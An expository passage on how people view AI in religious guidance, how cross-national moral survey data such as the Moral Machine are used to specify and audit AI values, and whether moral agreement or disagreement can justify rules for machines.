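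A better comparison would be a human actor who gives the same sermon after telling the audience that he doesn't believe it. If belief is what matters, he should inspire as little commitment as the robot. If he inspires much more, people must be reacting to something else about machines.

### Surveys of believers and pastors

For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), Pew Research Center asked 2,518 American adults in June 2025 how much of a role AI should play in "advising people about their faith in God". Seventy-three percent said none, 8 percent said a small role, 3 percent said a big one, and 16 percent were not sure. None of the other nine uses Pew listed met as much opposition. Sixty-six percent wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Only 36 percent wanted it to play no role in mental health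 support, so many Americans who would accept AI there don't want it to advise people about God.

Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) seems to report the opposite. Barna, a company that studies religion in America, surveyed 1,514 adults online in November 2025. Among practicing Christians, 48 percent would completely or somewhat trust AI's advice on growing spiritually. Thirty-four percent of them agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, as did 30 percent of all adults.

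The gap comes at least partly from differences in the questions. Pew asked what role AI should have in other people's faith, while Barna asked what respondents would trust themselves. People who trust neither AI nor pastors can also agree that an AI is as trustworthy as a pastor, although this is less likely for practicing Christians. The tendency to agree with survey statements could also have raised the share who agreed. Barna produced the research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

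Barna's survey also found both trust and worry. Of the practicing Christians, 83 percent were concerned that AI would misinterpret scripture, and 72 percent that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. In a separate survey of 442 Protestant pastors, 63 percent shared the concern about replacement, so pastors seem to worry about it less than churchgoers do. But only 12 percent of the pastors would trust AI with spiritual growth.

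Pastors are more open to AI as an assistant. Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,003 American Protestant pastors in September 2025. Ten percent regularly used AI for ministry and another 32 percent were experimenting with it. When asked to select their concerns from a list, 84 percent agreed that AI-generated content "must be edited assuming it contains errors", and 81 percent that it is hard to make AI tools use only reliable sources.

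Fewer pastors, 55 percent, chose the statement "God has always shared his Word through people, and AI isn’t a person". This objection is the closest to the credibility theory, and making AI more accurate would not answer it. Baptist pastors were more likely to choose it than Methodist pastors (66 percent versus 47 percent).

In a Lifeway survey, 44 percent of churchgoers approved of pastors preparing sermons with AI and 43 percent were opposed, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI’s impact on Christianity*. That is far more acceptance than Pew found for AI advice about faith, though the two surveys asked different groups. The credibility theory could explain the difference, because a pastor who reads out an AI's draft can still believe it and live by it. The theory also suggests that a pastor who hides the AI's help takes a risk, and 62 percent of the pastors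 listed failure to disclose it as a concern.

All of these surveys are American, and both surveys of clergy covered only Protestants. They can't show whether, for example, Muslims in Indonesia would accept an AI's explanation of the Quran. The studies in Kyoto and Singapore included people of other religions, but they measured reactions to a preacher, not to an adviser.

### An AI Jesus in a confessional

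For two months in 2024, visitors to a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, could talk to an AI version of Jesus. *Deus in Machina*, by Haslbauer, Reichherzer and colleagues, describes how they built it. A visitor sat down in the confessional booth and saw a bearded face on a screen behind the lattice. The program looked up Bible verses related to what the visitor said, and a language model used them to write a reply, which the face spoke. After a set number of exchanges, the program ended the conversation with a prayer or a blessing.

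The AI Jesus installation in a Lucerne church offered explanation, comfort and a little ritual. Visitors were told that it was not a confessional and that they should not reveal who they were. They brought up love, the afterlife, war and sexual abuse in the Church, according to Fox 13 News' *AI Jesus*. Most were over 40 and Catholic, as Jesus.ch reports in *900 Menschen reden mit KI-Jesus in Luzerner Kirche*, so interest was not limited to young people who like technology.

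Dataconomy reports that two-thirds of more than 230 people who gave feedback had a "spiritual experience". About 900 conversations took place, and people whom the machine had moved were probably more willing to give feedback. If nobody else had such an experience, the share would be only about

(2/3 × 230) / 900 ≈ 17 percent.

Even 17 percent would be about 150 people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine without beliefs cannot move anyone. It counts less against the theory that Jackson and colleagues tested, because a conversation can move people without making them more committed to a church. Most visitors came only once. Some called it a gimmick, according to The Independent's *‘AI Jesus’ takes confessions at Swiss church*, and others told the theologian who was often there that the answers lacked depth. The booth, the chapel and the theologian may also have contributed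 to the experience. But in an earlier trial without any of them, 18 people recruited through word of mouth and social media gave mostly favorable ratings to a voice-only version.

Online commenters have responded less favorably to worship services that use AI. Perera and Athukorala (2025), in *AI in the House of God*, analyzed YouTube comments on such services in Germany and Texas. Many commenters strongly opposed AI sermons because they thought AI has no soul, saw it as fulfilling biblical prophecy, or feared that people would worship it. The first reason fits the credibility theory, but the other two would apply even to a machine that had beliefs. People who comment on a video may be angrier than people who attend the service.

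People sometimes object to the role an AI claims. Zheng and colleagues recount that in 2024 an AI "priest" on Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of launch after a public backlash. They also cite Pope Leo XIV's 2026 warning against relying on AI as an oracle, though their own surveys suggest that religious Americans ask chatbots for moral advice more often than other Americans do.

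*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes more than 20 online discussions in which people used chatbots to interpret religious texts or find meaning because they had no human guide available. One user wrote, "I'll take AI over nothing." Other participants objected to giving AI any part in shaping religious beliefs.

Prayer seems to be more sensitive than reading. Participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) liked that an AI was private and outside their social circle, because they could ask it for guidance without embarrassment. But they found its presence in their relationship with God disturbing, even if its guidance was neutral. One participant worried that prayer would turn into asking for advice, or into talking to "a conversation partner that is not God".

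## Using cross-national moral data to specify and test AI values

Developers who have data on what people in many countries want from machines can build a system that chooses as the respondents did. Or they can build the system some other way, such as by training a language model on text, and use the data to audit its choices. Both uses are part of value specification, which means deciding which values an AI system should act on and stating them in a form that it can follow or be tested against.

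### A car that takes a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned Moral Machine answers into a four-step program that could choose for a driverless car in a moral dilemma. They reasoned that a machine can aggregate people's opinions even if ethicists cannot agree on principles. The program would decide only when the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

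1. Collect choices. The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each.
2. Model each voter. Twenty-three numbers describe an outcome, including how many of each of the 20 characters it involves. Each voter has a weight for every number, and the weighted sum is the outcome's score for that voter. The chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(score of x − score of z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores 0.5 higher, the voter prefers it 69 percent of the time.
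3. Average the weights of all voters. A car has a fraction of a second to decide, too little time to consult 1.3 million models.
4. Choose. In a dilemma, the car scores each outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under this model, the highest-scoring outcome also wins under the common voting rules, so a designer does not have to choose among those rules. To test how much averaging loses, they compared the averaged model with a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1 percent of those with ten.

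This test does not show that the individual models are right. Each has 23 weights fitted to about 14 answers, so many sets of weights would fit a visitor's answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. But that assumption pulls each model toward the average, so people with unusual views look more typical than they are.

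### Whose votes to count

Even if all voting methods give the same winner, somebody has to decide who votes and how much each vote counts. Suppose country A has 60 people, 40 percent of whom favor a rule for cars, and countries B and C have 20 people each, 60 percent of whom favor it. The rule has 24 supporters in A and 12 each in B and C, or 48 out of 100.

| Method | Result | People who get the outcome they favor |
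|---|---|---|
| Count people | Rejected everywhere, 52 to 48 | 52 |
| Count countries | Adopted everywhere, 2 to 1 | 48 |
| Let each country decide | Adopted in B and C, rejected in A | 60 |

Counting people gives everyone an equal say but can let one large country decide for the others, which counting countries prevents. The data don't determine which count is right. Letting each country decide satisfies the most people here, though 40 people still live under a rule they oppose, and it works only for machines whose behavior can change at a border.

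Noothigattu and colleagues count people, but only people who visited the website, so countries with more visitors have more influence on the car.

### How averaging treats minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined what happens to a minority when a system averages people's weights. They assumed two groups, with everyone within each group having the same preferences. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between the two arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of all dilemmas, and at 180 degrees they disagree on all of them.

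If the minority's share of the population is α and the angle between the groups is φ, averaging turns the majority's arrow toward the minority's by an angle t, where

tan t = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

The minority then wins t/φ of the disputes. For a minority of 20 percent, t is 14 degrees when the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, so the minority wins about 16 percent of disputes. When the groups disagree on five-sixths of dilemmas, it wins only 6 percent. The minority therefore gets less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

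This calculation gives both arrows the same length. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, people who choose more consistently have larger weights, so a minority that chooses consistently could have more influence than it does here.

Groups can also misreport their preferences. The majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel the minority's influence, and Feffer and colleagues show that whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to exaggerate, but people might if they knew their answers would control real cars.

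One alternative is random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and the minority prevails in proportion to its size. But critics object that this leaves too much to chance, especially in important decisions. With two groups, taking the median of each weight instead of the mean also discourages lying, but the majority always wins. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and suggest combining voting with discussion.

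### Comparing language models with people

To audit a model, researchers give it the same dilemmas people answered and compare the responses. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave each of 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 Moral Machine dilemmas as text. They calculated nine AMCEs for each model and the straight-line distance of these from the human ones.

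The models are from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Many models favored the same options as people, but more strongly. GPT-4 had AMCEs above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and for sparing more lives, compared with about 0.6 among people. In a direct choice between humans and pets, this means GPT-4 would spare the humans more than 95 percent of the time, while people would do so about 80 percent of the time. Newer versions were not reliably closer to people. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 had the smallest distance from human preferences, 0.6, while the later GPT-4o models were at 0.9 to 1.0.

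A smaller distance does not mean better values. The human AMCEs are about 0.5 for age, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness and 0.1 for sex. A model that ignored these four attributes but matched people exactly on the other five would have a distance of

√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.62.

By this measure, it would be no closer to people than GPT-4 is. Yet it would comply with the German commission's ban on distinctions based on personal features, and it would do what most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted when equal treatment was an option.

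Ahmad and Takemoto also compared every model with one pooled human profile, so their results can't show whether a model is closer to Americans than to Japanese people, for example. They suggest that the models' strong emphasis on saving more lives comes from Western values in the training data, but they did not test this.

### The same model in different languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) extended this kind of test beyond English. The most recent evidence is from *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its revised version tests 13 publicly downloadable models, including some from 2026, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its four sets of dilemmas, UniMoral, includes judgments collected separately from speakers of each language, so a model answering in Hindi can be compared with the majority judgment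 of Hindi-speaking respondents.

The models matched the English majority best, with an F1 score of 0.75 (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect). They scored 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation cannot explain these differences, because people judged the dilemmas in their own languages. But the models may understand Hindi less well, or the Hindi-speaking respondents may have been more divided, which would make their majority harder to predict. A low score therefore does not show that a model's values differ from those of the people who speak the language.

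The explanations models gave for their answers varied less than the answers did. In five languages the most common kind of reasoning was utilitarian (weighing good and bad consequences), while in Hindi it was reasoning about duties. This analysis covered one model's explanations, which a second model classified. One expert checked 40 explanations, in English and Hindi only, and mostly agreed with the second model's classifications.

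Farid and colleagues also tested whether people's moral foundations scores predicted the models' choices on the dilemmas those people had judged. Only four of the 30 possible links (five foundations in six languages) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. They also merged equality and proportionality into a single fairness score, which could hide opposite effects.

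Researchers can give a moral foundations questionnaire directly to a model. Farid and colleagues also did this, but put the results in an appendix because earlier work had found models' answers to psychological questionnaires unreliable. They cite a 2025 study by Aksoy that tested models in eight languages and found that their moral foundations profiles varied with the language of the questions. Even for people, these scores support few comparisons between countries. For a model, a high purity score also matters only if the model gives weight to purity when it advises someone.

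Farid and colleagues also summarize two audits from 2026. Mohammadi and colleagues found that models still match global values surveys less closely for non-Western countries than for Western ones. Russo and colleagues found that models reproduce human judgments better when people largely agree than when they are divided. If so, auditing a model only on dilemmas with a clear majority would make its judgments look closer to people's than they are.

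### Japan's score of zero

Audits can also go wrong because of how researchers rescale the human data. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) had language models decide whom a robot should help first. A care robot might have to choose between three residents with dementia and one, between a child and a grandparent, or between a chief executive and a homeless patient. The audit covered the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, each in its main language, and compared the models' choices with country scores from the Moral Machine's website.

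For sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. It would be natural to conclude that Japanese respondents did not care about numbers, or even that they always spared the smaller group. But the website calculates the scores as

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE),

using 117 countries. A score of zero means only that Japan had the weakest preference of the 117. Its AMCE was 0.374, so in a direct contest Japanese respondents spared the larger group about 69 percent of the time. Ng and Kasneci explain this in an appendix and note that respondents in all 130 countries in the original data favored sparing more lives. A developer who used the score as the probability of helping the larger group would build a robot for Japan that always helped the smaller one.

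Rescaling can also exaggerate differences. If the highest AMCE were 0.60, for example, the American score of 0.68 would mean an AMCE of about 0.53. Americans would then spare the larger group 76 percent of the time, only seven percentage points more often than Japanese respondents.

A country's score can change without anyone there changing their mind. When Ng and Kasneci recalculated the age scores using all 130 countries, some differed from the website's by as much as 0.12, probably because the website had left out Guernsey and Réunion, which have the two strongest preferences for the young. The formula also makes 0.50 the midpoint between the weakest and strongest preferences, although Ng and Kasneci describe it as the median country's score.

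Ng and Kasneci avoid most of these problems by using only the order of the countries. They took every pair of countries and checked whether the model favored, for instance, the larger group more often in the country with the stronger human preference. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is

τ = (pairs in the human order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs.

Across 864 pairs τ was 0.086, so the models hardly followed the human order. Telling a model which country it was in did not help. Adding examples of local tendencies raised τ to 0.319, but these examples were hints about the human data, so the improvement may partly show that models can follow hints. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

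The researchers' classification of failures is harder to defend. They consider a model that ranks Japan correctly but favors the smaller group there to be a less serious failure than one that gives the same answer in all four countries. They argue that the first model responds to culture and would be easier to correct. But a robot that helps the larger group everywhere follows the majority preference in all four countries, while a robot using the first model goes against it in Japan.

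It is also unclear how a robot should respond when countries share a preference but differ in its strength. Suppose 69 percent of choices in one country and 76 percent in another favor the larger group. A robot could always help the larger group in both countries, or it could match the percentages, which would amount to random dictatorship. Ng and Kasneci treat always giving the same answer as a warning sign, because it leaves no room for moral uncertainty. But care home residents might prefer a robot that follows a predictable rule to one that helps the smaller group about three times in ten to reflect divided opinion in their country.

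### Should a system follow its country's profile?

A national value profile summarizes a country's average answers so that a developer can adapt a system to that country. The main argument for using one is that a system without a profile still has default values, which may suit some countries better than others. In Ng and Kasneci's audit, the models ranked the country correctly and favored the same option as its people in about 31 percent of English cases and 32 percent of Spanish ones, compared with 19 percent in Chinese and 17 percent in Japanese. But around two-thirds of the English and Spanish successes came from models that gave nearly the same answer every time, so those successes probably reflect a fixed default that happened to fit.

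National profiles are also consistent with countries making their own laws. In the example of countries A, B and C, letting each country decide gave 60 people the outcome they favored, more than either global count did.

The main objection to using country profiles is that most disagreement is within countries, so a country's profile is a poor guide to what any one person wants. This matters little for a traffic rule, which has to be the same for everyone, but much more for a home assistant that could adapt to its owner.

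Profiles can also turn into stereotypes. The Moral Machine data used in the robot audit are from 2016 and 2017, and opinions can change quickly, as Kenyan views on divorce did. If robots in Japan kept acting on an old average, people might come to see that average as the Japanese view. Developers may also use language as a substitute for country, although Spain and Mexico share a language but belong to different Moral Machine clusters.

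Minorities' views can disappear from a profile altogether. An average for the United States would hide the differences Ge and colleagues found between what African Americans and European Americans want from AI. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that the data may reflect existing power structures within countries.

One reply is to ask individuals instead of relying on a profile. This works well when a choice affects only the person who makes it, such as whether an assistant should remind its owner to go to bed, but not when a robot has to choose between two residents who each want to be helped first.

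For such conflicts, developers can ask the people the system will affect. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, that used their voting method to decide which organizations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy. The voters knew far more about the decision than Moral Machine visitors knew about car crashes, and developers did not have to infer their values from their nationality.

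Another reply is to use cross-national data only to find contested cases. Where countries or people within them disagree, a developer could leave the decision to local law or to a human, and use a common default where they agree. Ng and Kasneci propose something similar, in which audits help regulators and developers decide when to enforce universal limits, adapt to local preferences or require human oversight.

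Developers can use cross-national data to find values on which countries disagree, but the results depend on the questions asked. In all 130 countries, Moral Machine respondents spared higher-status people more often than lower-status people. A developer who looked only for disagreement between countries would conclude that this preference was uncontested and could build it into a robot. Yet when the website's users could set a slider for status, most asked for equal treatment.

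## What agreement in judgment can and cannot establish

Moral Machine participants preferred to spare higher-status people, which shows that agreement across countries is a poor argument for a rule until we know what kind of agreement it is. Someone who appeals to agreement could mean that people agree now, that they are coming to agree, or that the norm they agree on is justified.

Showing that people agree now requires representative samples, questions that mean the same everywhere, and a clear statement of whether their judgments match in direction, ordering or strength. Showing that people are coming to agree requires asking the same questions in the same countries at least twice. Showing that the norm is justified requires an argument with at least one moral premise, which no survey can provide.

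### Why one survey cannot show a trend

The published Moral Machine answers cover only a year and a half, so they can't show whether differences between countries were shrinking or growing over the longer term. In that period, the share of answers that spared the young ranged from about 70 to 80 percent across countries. Ten years earlier, the range could have been 50 to 90 percent, which would mean countries had converged, or 74 to 76 percent, which would mean they had moved apart.

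Comparing age groups within one survey does not show whether moral judgments are converging across countries. If people in their twenties gave more similar answers across countries than people in their sixties, judgments might be converging, or young people everywhere might resemble each other in ways they will outgrow.

Values can also shift in the same direction across countries while the differences between those countries grow. *Cultures and Persons* describes research on emancipative values, which put individual freedom above obedience to the group. These values became more common in almost all the nations sampled, but they spread fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones.

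### Forty years of the World Values Survey

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested for convergence in values using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. The World Values Survey collected the answers in seven waves between 1981 and 2022. They used the 40 value questions asked in every wave, on matters such as divorce, cheating on taxes and the qualities children should learn. They rescaled all answers to a 0 to 1 scale and measured divergence in two ways.

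Value variation is the standard deviation of the country averages on one question in one wave. If it rises, countries are spreading out on that question. Value distinctiveness describes a single country:

distinctiveness = average over the 40 questions of |country's average − median of all country averages|.

In the third wave, for example, Albania averaged 0.57 on the importance of teaching children hard work and the median was 0.55, so this question contributes a distance of 0.02 to Albania's average.

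Both measures rose over time. Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 values, most of all on tolerance of personal choices. Variation grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on the importance of obedience in children. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did.

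The countries in the survey changed from wave to wave, so the apparent divergence could have come from a more varied set of countries. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries also differed more from one another in the two later decades than in the 1990s.

Thirteen of the 40 values, however, did not diverge, and the 33 countries were no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Neighboring countries became more alike while regions drew apart, and the association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, but countries whose citizens agreed more with each other tended to differ more from the rest of the world.

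On average, distinctiveness rose by only about 0.003 per wave, or 0.018 from the first wave to the seventh. This means a typical country moved about two points further from the middle on a 100-point scale. The large percentages come from a few questions.

Whether two societies appear to diverge can also depend on the measure. Between 2000 and about 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Jackson and Medvedev point out that the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. But acceptance grew by about half in each place, so Hong Kong's average remained about 60 percent of Canada's, and a researcher who compared ratios would have found no divergence.

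Jackson and Medvedev mention an earlier comparison of 18 countries that found a worldwide shift toward traits typical of rich Western countries. That finding is compatible with their own, because the earlier study measured the direction in which countries were changing, while they measured how far apart countries were.

The seven questions that diverged most concern sex, death and family life, so views on how a car should crash could change differently. The trend matters more for an AI assistant that gives advice about divorce or euthanasia in many countries, because its developers cannot assume that national differences on such subjects will fade on their own.

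Even if moral judgments in different countries became more alike, this might not be normative convergence, which is movement toward agreement on which norms are justified. People in two countries could come to give the same answer because they watch the same films, without having found better reasons for it. To detect normative convergence, researchers would have to track people's reasons as well as their answers.

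### The argument from agreement

Suppose people everywhere agree that a car should spare the larger of two groups. One could argue as follows that they are right.

1. People in very different societies judge that the car should spare the larger group.
2. They reached this judgment independently of each other.
3. When people reach the same judgment independently and in very different circumstances, it is probably correct.
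4. So the car probably should spare the larger group.

Many philosophers accept a cautious version of the third premise. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, assume that moral intuitions can justify moral views and note that acceptance in many cultures is often thought to strengthen an intuition. An intuition loses this support if it turns out to come from prejudice or bias.

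A common objection is that survey results don't imply what anyone ought to do. The philosopher John Harris compared the Moral Machine to trying to find out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. The objection defeats any argument that goes directly from the first premise to the conclusion. The third premise supplies the missing step, but it needs its own defense, and whether it holds depends on how reliable people's judgments are.

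A simple calculation shows why. Suppose we start with even odds that a judgment is correct, and n independent witnesses all endorse it. If each witness is right with probability p, the odds become

(p / (1 − p))ⁿ to 1.

Agreement magnifies whatever reliability people have, but it cannot show that they have any. If ten independent witnesses are each right 60 percent of the time and all agree, the odds are about 58 to 1 in favor of their verdict. If prejudice makes each of them right only 40 percent of the time, the same unanimous verdict gives odds of 58 to 1 against it. If nine of them merely repeat what the tenth told them, and the tenth is right 60 percent of the time, the odds in favor are only 1.5 to 1.

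Widely shared moral judgments may still be unreliable. Savulescu and colleagues point out that people once widely, and in some cases almost universally, held views now considered prejudice, such as the belief that women should be subordinate. They quote the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks our particular moral judgments probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that helped groups survive long ago. Evolution could also produce agreement. Natural selection favors helping relatives, for example, so people everywhere would approve of it whether or not it was right.

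The evolutionary explanation is not a problem for someone who thinks morality exists to make cooperation possible. On that view, a rule is right because it lets people live together to their mutual benefit, and evolution gave people a rough sense of which rules do that. The objection is much stronger against someone who thinks moral truths have nothing to do with survival or cooperation, since it would then be a coincidence if evolution had led people to them.

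Savulescu and colleagues instead reply that ethical theories also rest on intuitions, namely those of a few philosophers. Experiments suggest that irrelevant changes in wording sway philosophers too. Rejecting all intuitions would therefore undermine the theories that were supposed to replace them. This is a good reason not to ignore public judgments altogether, but it does not show that any particular judgment is reliable.

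In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) describe seeking moral consensus and encoding it in machines as the industry-standard approach. If engineers had done this when nearly everyone thought women should obey their husbands, their machines would have helped preserve that consensus.

The second premise, independence, is the weakest when the evidence comes from the Moral Machine. Its visitors saw the same pictures, had to choose between the same two outcomes, and were mostly young, educated men. Their countries also share history, religion and media. A standard approximation for the number of independent witnesses among n related ones is

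n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ were only 0.3, the 130 countries would count as 130 / 39.7, or about three.

The 60 societies that Curry and colleagues studied are closer to being independent of one another, but we know their values only through what ethnographers chose to write down.

### The argument from disagreement

Moral skeptics argue from disagreement. In Pew's survey, for example, nearly all Nigerians but very few Swedes called homosexuality morally unacceptable. Skeptics argue that if people could discover a correct answer, careful people would tend to find it and agree. Since they have not agreed, skeptics conclude that probably either there is no correct answer or nobody can know it.

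The usual reply to the skeptic is that many moral disagreements arise between people who share a principle but believe different facts or live in different circumstances. A disagreement would support the skeptic only if it survived when both sides accepted the same facts, pictured the same situation and reasoned impartially.

People who disagree about whether a robot should rescue a blind person or a sighted one first may be disagreeing about facts. Savulescu and colleagues describe evidence that most people, doctors included, are poor at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, while disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. Someone who learned this might change their verdict without changing the principle behind it.

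Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, remarks that in traffic as dense as Manhattan's, pedestrians who never jaywalk may never get across the street. People in cities with few safe crossings could excuse jaywalkers because they blame only those who had a reasonable alternative, a principle that people elsewhere also accept. Researchers could test this by telling respondents in several countries that there is a crossing ten meters away, or none for a kilometer. If national differences disappear when everyone pictures the same street, they were not differences in principle.

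This reply probably does not work for every disagreement. A Swede and a Nigerian could accept all the same facts about how gay couples live and still disagree. Some of these disputes also depend on beliefs about God's commands, and it is unclear whether those beliefs count as factual.

Even a fundamental disagreement would not prove the skeptic right, because people can disagree about questions that have answers, as they once did about the shape of the earth. But anyone who treats agreement as evidence that a norm is correct should also treat disagreement as some evidence that at least one side is unreliable. It would be inconsistent to cite the Moral Machine's finding that people across cultures prefer to spare more lives, and then dismiss Pew's finding that countries disagree about homosexuality as irrelevant.

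People can agree in judgment for different reasons. People in two countries could want an AI system to refuse medical questions, in one country because they trust their doctors and in the other because they think the system is often wrong. If the system improved, people in the second country would change their judgment and the agreement would end.

Relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgment depends on a group's beliefs and practices. If so, a good survey of a society would describe part of what makes its norms correct, not just provide evidence about them. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, cite a recent argument that relativism may be more convincing than belief in one true morality. They also mention philosophers who think moral views will remain so diverse that we should look for a political solution rather than a moral one.

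### The dispute over the Moral Machine

Philosophers have criticized the Moral Machine on several grounds. Jaques's main objection is that "an algorithm isn’t a person, it’s a policy". A visitor to the site decides who should die in one accident, while a programmer's rule applies to every accident and changes how people live. Jaques also regards the site's use of irrelevant categories, such as executives and homeless people, as a serious flaw.

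Jaques gives the example of a car that always avoids pedestrians in the street, even if it has to swerve onto the sidewalk. The rule may look right in a single case, but if every car followed it, the street would be safer than the sidewalk, and sensible people would walk in the street. A rule that sacrifices jaywalkers amounts to the death penalty for a minor offense. Thinking about policy also brings up options the website left out, such as guardrails, better-placed crosswalks and clear views of the road. For the few cases that remain, she suggests that the right rule may involve chance.

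Chen and Xie's participants were somewhat stricter with engineers who program a robot than with a repairman at the switch, which is weak evidence that people judge policies differently from individual decisions.

Hubert Etienne criticizes the method. As summarized in Rigley's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2022), he argues that visitors gave quick first reactions, and that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He adds that people settle moral questions by reasoning and debate, not by voting. This objection is stronger against Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, which would use the answers to steer a car, than against the original experiment, which described what people prefer. Rigley finds the distinction between describing and prescribing the most compelling part of Etienne's case, and is less persuaded by his general opposition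 to driverless cars.

Harris goes further and calls the project useless. He thinks public morality develops slowly through history, art and personal experience, so clicks on a website do not measure it. He also argues that the law already limits who may be killed. In 1884, an English court ruled that necessity did not excuse murder by shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy to survive.

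Paulo and colleagues, who defend the use of public preferences, reply that laws can change and that a preference is not immoral merely because it conflicts with one. Legal systems also differ. In German law, a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another off a plank that can carry only one of them acts illegally but is not punished. Most importantly, the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas legislators can decide calmly and in advance how millions of cars should behave. This answers Harris's legal argument well, but Paulo and colleagues thereby concede Jaques's point that the two decisions are different.

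In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the experiment's creators write that nobody should translate the answers directly into policy or hand them to engineers as code. They want policymakers to know where the public disagrees with them, so that policymakers can prepare for the reaction and explain their decision. Critics often suppose that the creators claim more for their data than this.

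But they also suggest using public preferences as a tiebreaker when experts disagree. Their example is the German commission, which recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited weighing victims against each other. If public preferences settle such a conflict, the public has decided the policy. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good the data are and on what entitles the public to decide.

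### Testing judgments against principles

Savulescu and colleagues propose a three-stage procedure, collective reflective equilibrium, that uses public judgments without simply following them. They adapt it from the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public, and a group of policymakers, experts and citizens tests them against several ethical theories.

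1. Screen the data. The group discards answers that depend on wording, order or passing moods, and checks that respondents represent the population and had time to think. Where possible, it compares what people say with what they do.
2. Compare the remaining judgments with the main ethical theories and with existing guidelines.
3. Decide. A widely held judgment that most theories support has a strong claim to shape policy. The group rejects a judgment that no reasonable theory supports, however popular it is. Where theories conflict, public opinion carries more weight.

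Bauer (2026) reports that a national research program in Singapore is named after the method and covers AI, among other subjects.

Agreement among moral theories raises the same problem as agreement among countries, because the theories are not independent. Philosophers have spent decades adjusting them to fit many of the same intuitions. If utilitarians and contractualists both favor saving more lives partly because a theory with a different conclusion would have seemed absurd, counting them as two confirmations overstates the support for that view.

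Another middle position treats public judgments as evidence of what people will accept as legitimate. On this view, a rule for machines that share the road with everyone needs more than a good argument, because people who never agreed to the rule have to live with it. Savulescu and colleagues also accept a version of this view, saying that in a democracy, public support is a reason for a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it.

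This position does not require people to be reliable judges of what is right. It requires asking them what rules they would accept, which may differ from the rules they prefer. People often accept laws they voted against if they think the procedure was fair, and may reject a rule they like if a company imposed it. The Moral Machine recorded visitors' preferences, not what they would accept. Referendums have a related weakness. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often produce coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences.

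### Should cars spare the young?

Suppose a legislature has to decide whether driverless cars may favor the younger of two people. Respondents in every Moral Machine country tended to favor the young when they had to choose. But most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a car to ignore age when they had that option. So people may currently agree only that if age counts, it should count in favor of the young. The published data cover a single period, so they do not show whether countries are converging on this view.

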